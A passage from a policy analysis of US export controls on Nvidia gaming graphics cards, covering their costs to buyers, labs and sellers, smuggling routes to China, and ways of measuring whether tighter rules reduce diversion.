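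Artists and AI students have more to lose because they often need memory more than speed. The RTX 5080 has 16 GB, half as much as the RTX 5090. If a film scene or AI model doesn't fit in the card's memory, the work runs far more slowly or not at all. AMD's RX 7900 XTX has 24 GB and isn't controlled, but much rendering and AI software works best on Nvidia cards. Chinese customs also blocks the 24 GB RTX 5090 D V2, so a student in China who wants an Nvidia card with more memory may have to pay a smuggler around $13,000. That is $6,000 more than the price in the United States, and the card probably comes without a warranty.

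Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil could face similar shortages. If the November 2026 rule requires an individual license for an RTX 5090 and local distributors don't apply for one, shops will run out. Buyers could not lawfully avoid the rule by ordering from Germany or bringing a card home from Japan, because both count as reexports. People who already own a controlled card may also lose money if resale platforms stop accepting it.

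### University labs and small AI firms

Published projects show that some academic AI research runs on gaming cards. The Tsinghua team trained its model on RTX 5090s because they were cheap, and the LLMQ software is designed for researchers with one to four such cards. These examples help to estimate what a lab would lose, but they don't show what share of university research depends on gaming cards.

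Renting H200s would have raised the cost of the Tsinghua team's training run from $6,900 to about $19,000, by the team's own comparison. A well-funded lab could pay the difference, but a group that trains dozens of experimental models a year would have to train fewer.

A lab that buys its hardware would lose less from tighter controls at October 2026 prices. Four RTX 5090s cost about $28,000 and provide 85% of the 8-bit training speed of one H100, which costs about $30,000. A German university that could no longer get gaming cards could switch to data-center GPUs for about the same money. If RTX 5090s returned to their list price of $1,999, four would cost about $8,000, and the university would lose much more by switching.

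Labs and startups in the five newly restricted countries can't switch so easily, because data-center GPUs need a license there too. Suppose a small company in Jakarta wants 24 RTX 5090s, worth $168,000, to run a model like Kimi K2 for local customers. If it can't get a license, its simplest alternative is to rent computing power from an American cloud company, which can import the chips under the exemption for US-headquartered firms. Indonesia would then lose some of its AI industry to American cloud companies. Renting also wouldn't suit a hospital or law firm that wanted its own cards to keep confidential data in the building.

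### How much gaming revenue is at stake

Gaming is a small part of Nvidia's business. Nvidia (2025) reported worldwide gaming revenue of $4.3 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 30% from a year earlier and 7.5% of the company's total. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report* gives a share of 11.45%, but that figure is for Nvidia's graphics segment, which includes products other than gaming cards.

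Nvidia's latest results make gaming revenue harder to isolate. In the quarter to October 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of the company's $115.8 billion in revenue. The other $8.2 billion came from a category called Edge Computing, which grew by 42% in a year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. That growth implies the category brought in about $5.8 billion a year earlier. If Nvidia has moved all its gaming revenue into Edge Computing, gaming made up about three quarters of the category a year earlier, and the same share now would be about $6 billion.

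None of these filings gives gaming sales in China or Southeast Asia. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's annual accounts, attributes $19.7 billion of the company's $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026 to customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. That figure covers all products, and it excludes chips that Asus or MSI buys for cards it later sells in Shanghai, because that revenue counts as Taiwanese. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary had revenue of $104 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), but that includes some revenue from Taiwan and China.

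If makers shipped 900,000 RTX 5090s in a year and the five restricted countries took 5% of them, roughly 45,000 card sales would be at stake, worth $315 million at $7,000 each. Nvidia's total revenue reaches that amount in about six hours, and the company receives only part of the retail price. While the cards are scarce, it can also sell the same chips elsewhere. Further restrictions on the RTX 5090 in China would cost Nvidia little lawful revenue, because distributors there already need a license for it. Extending the control to the RTX 5080 would cost much more, since Chinese shops can still sell that card freely.

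Local distributors and shops bear more of the loss because they can't move their business to Germany. A Malaysian distributor that sold 2,000 RTX 5090s a year at a 5% margin would lose $700,000 in gross profit.

### Compliance costs for large and small sellers

BIS estimates that a license application takes 29.7 minutes, or about $40 of staff time at $80 an hour. An application that requires asking the customer questions, researching ownership and getting legal advice could easily take 20 hours, or $1,600. The cost per card depends mostly on the size of the order.

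| Cards in the order | Cost per card at 29.7 minutes | Cost per card at 20 hours | 20 hours as a share of a $7,000 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $39.60 | $1,600 | 23% |
| 10 | $3.96 | $160 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $0.40 | $16 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | Less than $0.01 | $0.16 | 0.002% |

For a large distributor, waiting can cost more than the paperwork. If it has already paid for the cards and borrows at 8% a year, holding them for BIS's 2023 average wait of 38 days adds about $58 a card. The market price may also fall while the cards sit in the warehouse.

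Customer checks are harder on small resellers because some of the costs don't depend on sales. Suppose screening software and training cost a shop $10,000 a year and it sells 40 controlled cards. That is $250 a card, or 71% of its gross profit at a 5% margin. A distributor that spends $100,000 a year and sells 10,000 cards pays $10 a card, or 3% of its gross profit at the same margin. The shop would probably stop selling RTX 5090s, even if all its customers were gamers.

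### The halt in shipments to Southeast Asia

Sellers sometimes respond to a new control by stopping sales that the law still allows. Nvidia may have done this in November 2026, when it halted shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A week after the new rule took effect, the server makers Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders go out, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Straits Times.

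The reported halt did not cover consumer cards. TechSpot says it applied to servers built around Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, and *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) says it applied to AI GPUs for data centers. Neither mentions graphics cards sold in shops. The halt might have affected servers fitted with RTX 5090s, but no such case has been reported.

Whether Nvidia went further than the law depends on who the buyers were. A local company in Malaysia needs a license for these servers, so Nvidia must wait for BIS approval before shipping them. If Nvidia also stopped orders for exempt US-headquartered companies, or shipments covered by the 30-day relief, it went beyond its legal duty. The news reports describe the halt by country and mention no exceptions for American buyers. But the halt did not match the rule exactly, because Nvidia left out Brazil, which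 faces the same license requirement.

Uncertainty seems to have been a major cause. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, and nobody knew how long the halt would last. An executive at a cloud provider facing the 90-day deadline told the Financial Times, "No one knows how to apply for this license." The delay also threatened projects that hadn't received any chips. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. TechSpot reports that some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project. BIS probably intended something close to this, since the rule aims to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips. Any delays to hospitals, banks and universities that wanted servers for their own use would be less intended.

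The same thing could happen to gaming cards, and Nvidia would have less reason to avoid it. Data centers provide 93% of its revenue, so a mistake with a shipment of RTX 5090s could put a far more valuable business at risk. If the rules for gaming cards in Singapore remain unclear, Nvidia's safest choice is to send the cards to other countries. BIS could prevent this with little effort by stating whether license exception ACA covers the five countries and by publishing a sample application for distributors.

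### How the affected governments responded

The governments' first responses came before the Financial Times reported the halt, so they concern the rule itself. None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly opposed it in the statements collected by Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*:

- **Singapore** said it did not condone companies using their links to the country to evade other countries' laws. It was discussing the details with American officials and the effects with local companies.
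- **Thailand** said it was prepared for the rule. Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, did not want the country to be "a hub for transshipment" to China and promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centers.
- **Indonesia** was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect their operations and investment.
- **Malaysia** had announced three days before the rule that it was checking with customs whether companies had reexported imported chips, and whether they had done so lawfully.

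They may have cooperated partly because of what they stood to lose. Besides threatening import restrictions, the Bureau of Industry and Security had warned that it could lower a country's status in the US export control system for tolerating evasion and add the companies involved to its Entity List. The billions of dollars already invested in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia give those governments another reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

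The United States also needs help from foreign governments. Earlier in 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, formerly a big Nvidia customer in the region. Ang reports that they found unused server racks with missing GPUs, which suggested the chips had never been installed there. American agents could not have searched the site on their own. This cooperation matters even more for gaming cards, which rarely pass through American customs.

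A foreign government may be less willing to help enforce a control that mostly inconveniences its own gamers and shopkeepers. Several allies objected even to the AI Diffusion Rule, which largely spared gaming cards. Under a stricter rule for consumer GPUs, BIS could therefore lose some of the foreign inspections it would depend on. It could reduce that risk by letting local authorities approve reliable distributors, or by sharing the names of suspicious buyers with those authorities.

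### Do lost sales help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics of export controls argue that every sale an American company loses gives a Chinese rival a customer, money and experience. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the United States should keep selling chips to Chinese companies so that they remain dependent on American technology. In late 2025, Nvidia said it was "disappointed" that it could not ship its current chips to China, and TrendForce listed this problem alongside the threat from rising rivals.

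Supporters of the controls reply that China will develop its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. Beijing's actions fit this view. Chinese customs officers reportedly blocked H200s after Washington had allowed their sale, and later the RTX 5090 D V2.

Customers headquartered in China provided 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2024, 19% the next year and 9% in the year to January 2026, according to the company's accounts. Part of the latest fall came from rapid growth elsewhere, but revenue from Chinese customers also dropped, from $25.0 billion to $19.7 billion. In its outlook for the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China, and secwatch.observer reports the same assumption for the following quarter. Yet the company's total revenue doubled in a year. For now, losing most of the Chinese market does not seem to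 have left Nvidia short of money for research.

It isn't clear from these figures who gained the lost business. After four years of controls, Chinese chips have replaced some American ones, and ChinaTalk estimates that they provided nearly a third of China's computing power in April 2026. But demand for American chips remains. TechSpot reports that leading Chinese labs still rely heavily on Nvidia to develop their best models, especially in the early stages of training.

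When an American company loses a sale because of tighter export controls, how much a Chinese chipmaker gains depends on whether it is short of customers or production capacity. If Huawei has unsold AI chips, it benefits immediately because it can sell them to the new customer. If it already sells every chip it can make, another customer won't increase its output this year, although higher prices and advance orders could pay for new factories later.

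Controls on a few top gaming cards would add little to either effect. If stricter enforcement stopped 100,000 smuggled RTX 5090s a year, and the buyers spent the full $13,000 a card on Chinese AI chips instead, Chinese makers would gain $1.3 billion. That is about a quarter of the fall in Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers in its last financial year. Many buyers would probably choose another foreign card or rent computing power, so the real gain would be smaller.

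The risk would be greater in the market for gaming cards. Chinese designers have a tiny share of the world market for desktop cards. A newcomer has to make its card and driver work with thousands of games, which is hard without a large base of paying users. As long as the RTX 5080 and cheaper cards remain on sale in China, a local designer has to compete with them for nearly every gamer. A control that reached mid-range cards would remove that competition where a Chinese company could most easily catch up. This is a stronger reason to keep the threshold high than any likely loss of RTX 5090 sales.

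### The cost per diverted card

The comparison below is between a KYC duty for bulk orders of gaming cards and a license requirement for every covered card. It uses the earlier illustrative market of 1,000,000 cards a year, of which 10,000 are diverted, with the same 278 large orders. As before, checks catch 90% of diverted cards and wrongly flag 5% of lawful ones. The comparison also assumes that all the sellers are outside the United States and that every order besides those 278 is for a single card.

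For the KYC duty, the assumptions are:

- A hundred distributors each spend $100,000 a year on staff, record systems and quarterly reports.
- Sellers spend 4 hours checking each large order and another 40 hours on each of the 82 that they flag, at $80 an hour.
- Sellers clear the lawful orders they flag, but the delay costs buyers $300 a card.
- BIS employs ten people at $200,000 each to analyze the reports.

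For the license, they are:

- The seller spends 29.7 minutes on each application, at $80 an hour.
- An official spends an hour reviewing each application, at $100 an hour.
- Each lawful buyer would pay $100 to avoid the wait.
- BIS refuses the 5% of lawful buyers it wrongly flags, at a cost of $500 to each.

| Yearly cost | KYC duty for bulk orders | License for every card |
|---|---|---|
| Distributors' staff and systems | $10.00 million | Not counted |
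| Checks or applications | $0.35 million | $38.5 million |
| Delays to lawful buyers | $0.30 million | $99.0 million |
| Wrong refusals | None | $24.8 million |
| Government staff | $2.00 million | $97.2 million |
| **Total** | **$12.65 million** | **$259.5 million** |
| Diverted cards stopped | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| **Cost per diverted card stopped** | **About $1,800** | **About $28,800** |

For each card it stops, the KYC duty costs about a quarter of an RTX 5090's October price, while the license requirement costs more than four times that price. The license requirement stops 1,800 more cards than the KYC duty, but stopping them costs an extra $247 million, or about $137,000 per card. BIS would also need nearly 490 more officials to process the license applications, because it would receive 25 times as many as it did for all goods in fiscal 2023.

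Both options become less effective once smugglers adapt. If smugglers moved half of the diverted cards in large orders to small ones, the KYC duty would stop 3,600 cards at a cost of about $3,500 each. If half of all diverted cards went through hired buyers whose applications looked normal, the license would stop 4,500 at a cost of about $57,700 each. A card counts as stopped here if a particular sale did not go ahead, but the smuggler may still find one elsewhere.

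Most of these inputs are guesses, but only large errors would reverse the ranking. The KYC duty would cost about $7,300 per card stopped even if distributors spent five times as much on it, while the license would cost about $15,100 even if waiting and wrong refusals cost lawful buyers nothing. At the original costs, the KYC duty would be worse value only if it stopped fewer than about 440 of the 10,000 diverted cards, which could happen if nearly all smugglers learned to buy in small quantities.

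## Judging whether a tightening has worked

A cost per diverted card is of little use unless officials can estimate how many cards a rule stopped. Nobody can observe that number, because it depends on what smugglers would have done without the rule. Officials have to infer it from prices, listings, customs records, seizures and the hardware that Chinese developers use.

### What success would look like

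A tightening succeeds if AI developers in countries of concern end up with less useful computing power than they would otherwise have had, and the burden on lawful buyers is acceptable. The amount of smuggling is a poor measure of success because a ban on lawful sales pushes some buyers to smugglers even if the total supply falls.

In the three months after the United States began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, at least $1 billion of restricted chips reached China, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. Epoch AI puts China's earlier H20 imports at almost $18 billion. If China bought those chips over about five quarters, it imported an average of $3.6 billion a quarter, so $1 billion of smuggled chips would have replaced less than a third of the lost trade.

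The tightening looks much less successful when measured in computing power instead of dollars. Epoch AI converts the lawful H20s to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 44,000 a quarter. It converts the smuggled chips to about 44,000 as well, because many of them were much faster B200s. Total supply still fell if some of that smuggling would have happened anyway.

BIS should therefore state its aim before a rule takes effect, in terms it can check later. For consumer GPUs, the aim might be that a year after the rule takes effect, a Chinese company buying 1,000 identical RTX 5090s has to pay at least 50% more than an American company would and wait at least three months for them.

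### Prices and quantities on offer in China

The gap between a card's price in China and its price elsewhere roughly measures how hard it is to smuggle in one more card, because the gap has to cover the smuggler's freight, risk and profit. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites news reports suggesting that smuggled data-center chips cost little more in 2024 than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. The controls had apparently added little to the buyers' costs.

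Higher demand can also widen the price gap. If the price rises and sales fall, supply has probably tightened. If both rise, demand has grown. A narrow gap can mean that smuggling is easy or that Chinese buyers have found a better alternative.

A worldwide shortage raises prices everywhere, so officials should also compare the controlled card with an uncontrolled one. Suppose the RTX 5090 costs 60% more in China than in the United States, and the RTX 5080 costs 10% more. Dividing 1.6 by 1.1 gives 1.45, so the control probably accounts for a premium of about 45%. The true figure could be higher, because buyers who settle for the RTX 5080 push up its Chinese price too.

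Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings offering controlled servers and 75 offering single cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling servers reported an average of about 1,200 GPUs and those selling cards about 400. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 GPUs, close to Grunewald and Fist's estimate of around 100,000 H100s for December 2024.

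Grunewald and Fist consider this figure unreliable, because some listings are probably fake and the largest deals never appear online. Two sellers may also advertise the same stock, and a platform that removes listings makes the market look smaller even if trade continues in private. Test orders would be more informative. An investigator could ask the same brokers for 500 RTX 5090s every quarter and record how many could supply them, at what price and how soon.

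### Trade statistics and seizures

A jump in a transit country's GPU imports may mean that GPUs are being diverted or that companies are building data centers there. Malaysia's GPU imports from Taiwan reached $2.74 billion in April 2025, up 3,400% from 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. Malaysia was also attracting billions of dollars in data center investment, so the import total alone can't show how many GPUs stayed there.

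Comparing import and export records for the same route gives better evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although two customs services can also classify the same goods differently. These figures cover servers, so they would not include RTX 5090s shipped as separate cards.

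Records of individual shipments are more specific but reveal very little of the diversion. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the gap in Malaysia's server trade alone.

The number of seizures depends on enforcement as well as smuggling. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026) and intercepted another shipment in October (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips only in 2025, so a lack of earlier seizures would not show that little was being smuggled.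 In the October case, officials did not name the chips' maker, the buyer or the destination (Popular AI, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, 2026), so even a link to China is an inference.

The table shows how the same rise in seizures can mean opposite things. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Cards shipped a month | Share caught | Cards seized | Cards that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
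| Before the rule | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |
| Better policing | 500 | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| More smuggling | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 1,900 |

Random inspections would help separate the last two cases. If officers choose boxes at random, the share containing smuggled cards depends on how common smuggling is, not on how many tips the officers received.

### What Chinese developers report using

Of 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025, Grunewald and Fist counted only two trained on Chinese chips. This shows strong demand for foreign hardware, but not how or when developers obtained it. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, on H800s, which Chinese companies could import legally until late 2023. The two models mainly showed what a company could do with chips imported lawfully more than a year earlier, though many commentators took them as proof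 that the controls had failed.

Procurement contracts are more current. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) identifies at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts that Chinese universities and research institutions signed between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Buyers often include the GPUs in large orders for many products, so a search will miss some. Stricter enforcement also gives developers more reason to conceal which chips they use, so fewer mentions of a chip may only mean that they have become more discreet.

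For gaming cards, even an open admission is ambiguous, since a university may have imported them lawfully under NAC.

### The RTX 4090 after October 2023

BIS announced the restriction on the RTX 4090 on October 17, 2023, a month before it took effect, and buyers and sellers reacted within two days. Zheng and Fan (2023) reported in *Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs Sell Out, Prices Soar* that vendors at Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's big electronics market, raised the price by 20% in a day and that some sold out. TweakTown (2023) and TechCentral's *Nvidia’s RTX 4090 graphics card caught up in US-China trade war* (2023) reported higher prices. By late November the card cost more than $2,000 in the United States, according to Wccftech's *Chinese Factories Dismantling Thousands of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 "Gaming" GPUs*.

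| Date | Place | Price | Change from launch price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China | 12,999 yuan | | TweakTown |
| October 18, 2023 | Shenzhen | About 16,700 yuan | +28% | Calculated from Zheng and Fan |
| October 19, 2023 | Shenzhen | 20,000 yuan | +54% | Zheng and Fan |
| October 19, 2023 | China | About 26,000 yuan | +100% | TweakTown |
| October 20, 2023 | China, highest prices | About 29,000 yuan | +123% | TechCentral |
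| Late November 2023 | United States | More than $2,000 | +25% | Wccftech |

Li reported that some sellers on the shopping site JD.com asked nearly 50,000 yuan, but that doesn't show anyone paid it. At October 2023 exchange rates, 26,000 yuan was about $3,560, or 78% more than a $2,000 card in the United States. This comparison is rough because the American price is from a month later. At launch prices, the difference was only 11%.

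The restriction first increased the flow of cards to China. Nvidia was reportedly rushing shipments there before the deadline (Law, 2023, *NVIDIA Rushing RTX 4090 Shipments To China Before US Export Ban*). Wccftech suggested that this contributed to the shortage elsewhere. Nvidia's website sold out, and PC Gamer's *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms* found no cards near list price at the usual online shops.

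Some of the stock soon moved from gaming to AI. By November 24, Chinese factories were taking RTX 4090s apart and rebuilding them to fit servers, according to TechPowerUp's *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* (2023). Managers at one factory told the Financial Times that it converted about 1,000 gaming cards in November and more than 4,000 in December (Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*). The factory's main customers were public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stockpiled enough data-center chips.

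If all 5,000 were RTX 4090s, their combined TPP equaled that of about 1,700 H100s. Importers could lawfully bring in cards until November 17, so the conversions don't prove that cards got past the control.

An evaluation that started on November 17 would miss the rush to import cards before the deadline. Suppose China normally imported 10,000 RTX 4090s a month, received 40,000 in the month between the announcement and the deadline, and then got 2,000 a month from smugglers. Four months after the announcement it would have received 46,000 cards, compared with 40,000 without the restriction. The restriction would start to reduce the total only in the fifth month. After a year China would have 62,000 cards instead of 120,000.

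Even that reduction would overstate the loss of computing power, because Chinese companies could soon buy the RTX 4090 D, which is only about a tenth slower in AI work.

Evidence on later availability is less precise. In 2025 Gamers Nexus met middlemen who connected buyers with suppliers of restricted GPUs. The ALX smuggling case, in which the alleged exports continued until July 2025, reportedly also involved RTX 4090s. Some buyers therefore seem to have wanted the original card even when a lawful substitute was on sale.

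The restriction ended ordinary retail imports of the RTX 4090 but probably did little to reduce the computing power available to Chinese AI developers in its first months. Its longer-term effect is uncertain because nobody has published the size of the stockpile or of the later illicit trade. A shorter notice period would have limited the stockpiling.

### Estimates of how many chips reached China

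In *AI chip smuggling into China*, the first IAPS study of smuggling, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected hundreds of controlled chips to reach China in 2023. For 2025, they considered two ways Chinese buyers could smuggle on a large scale. Many shell companies could place small orders with distributors, which might yield 1,500 chips a year. Or a few front companies could run real cloud services and order in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, which might yield 14,000. Allowing for other uncertainties, they settled on an estimate of 5,500.

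Grunewald and Fist estimated smuggling in 2024 by extrapolating from press reports about how many sellers there were in China and how much each sold. Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it started from publicly alleged cases of diversion, which total almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, then discounted doubtful allegations and added an allowance for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by sales per seller.

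| Study | Period | Central estimate (chips) | Range (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | 2023 | Hundreds | 25 to 5,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird | 2025, if buyers aimed for large quantities | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as reported by Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

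Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, above the top of the range that Grunewald and Aird gave two years earlier. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% is detected, most likely about a quarter. For every 100,000 H100 equivalents detected, the true total would be 125,000 if the detection rate were 80% and a million if it were 10%.

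The three latest estimates are close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed some of Grunewald and Fist's assumptions about sellers. An error in those assumptions would affect all three estimates.

These studies contain almost no information about consumer cards. Grunewald and Aird's two scenarios cover only the A100 and H100. Epoch AI lists no gaming cards in its cases and counts the ALX case as about 1,600 H100s. The totals are also too uncertain to be used to detect a change in the gaming-card trade. A hundred thousand RTX 5090s equal 42,000 H100-equivalents, while the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for all smuggling are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart.

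### First signs from the November 2026 rule

Less than three weeks after BIS began requiring licenses for five more countries, the Financial Times reported that smugglers were buying restricted Nvidia chips in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Denmark and sending them to China through Hong Kong (TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026)). Smugglers reportedly find European distributors easier to deal with because a sale to a local customer there attracts less scrutiny than a sale to a buyer in parts of Asia (Hindustan Times' *Smugglers reroute Nvidia chips to China through Europe amid US crackdown* (2026)).

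Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, links this shift to the November 2026 license requirement. But people in the trade told the Financial Times that the shift began in late 2025 and grew in recent months, so the rule can't have started it, though it may have sped it up. Early December is also too soon to judge the rule, because some shipments already en route were exempt for 30 days.

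The same people described the European routes as smaller and less reliable. The Southeast Asian routes could carry large training servers, while the European ones mostly carry individual chips that buyers must assemble into working systems. This suggests the flow of servers has shrunk. Gaming cards are easier to reroute, since a boxed RTX 5090 needs no assembly and a German shop can sell one to a local buyer without a license. Smugglers who can no longer move servers might switch to cards.

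Several chip sellers said that the Chinese price of an RTX 5090 had risen from 20,000 yuan to 50,000 in five months, but most of that period came before the rule. The new price, about $7,500, is only 7% above the $7,000 that American buyers were paying in October, so a worldwide shortage may explain much of the rise. It is also far below the 91,999 yuan that Peddie cited for illegal sales. If the lower price is typical, a smuggler who risks only the goods would lose money once investigators stopped one shipment in 15, rather than nearly half at the higher price.

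Shortages of data-center chips have probably raised demand for gaming cards too. TechSpot, citing a congressional document, reports that Washington approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but most were never shipped.

### Telling a flow that moved from one that shrank

Officials have to add up the cards smuggled through all plausible routes to find out whether smuggling has shrunk. Suppose smugglers sent 10,000 cards a month through Southeast Asia and 500 through Europe before the rule, and 2,000 and 5,000 afterwards. Southeast Asia lost 8,000 and Europe gained 4,500, so 56% of the lost flow moved to Europe. The total fell by a third, from 10,500 to 7,000. An official who watched only Southeast Asia would report a fall of 80%, and one who watched only Europe would report a tenfold increase.

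Officials won't have real smuggling figures, so they would have to look for lawful-looking orders above the level that local demand explains. An extra 4,500 cards a month would stand out more in Denmark than in Germany. Officials could also mistake winter holiday sales for rerouting unless they compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

Evidence from inside China can then help to distinguish the two outcomes:

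| Evidence | If the flow moved | If the flow shrank |
|---|---|---|
| China's price gap, compared with that of an uncontrolled card | Widens, then returns to about its old level | Stays wider |
| Delivery time for a test order of 500 cards | Lengthens, then recovers | Stays longer, or brokers decline the order |
| First distributors of cards bought in China, traced by serial number | Mostly in new countries | No clear change, unless some of the flow also moved |
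| Cost of renting GPUs in China | Settles after a temporary rise | Stays higher |

A fall in Chinese demand could narrow the price gap even if fewer cards arrived, so officials should read the first row together with the second. Investigators can use serial numbers to trace the route cards take, but not to measure how many arrive. If they bought 50 RTX 5090s in Shenzhen each quarter and the share first sold in Europe rose from 5% to 70%, they would know where to send inspectors but would still need prices and delivery times to judge whether fewer cards were arriving.
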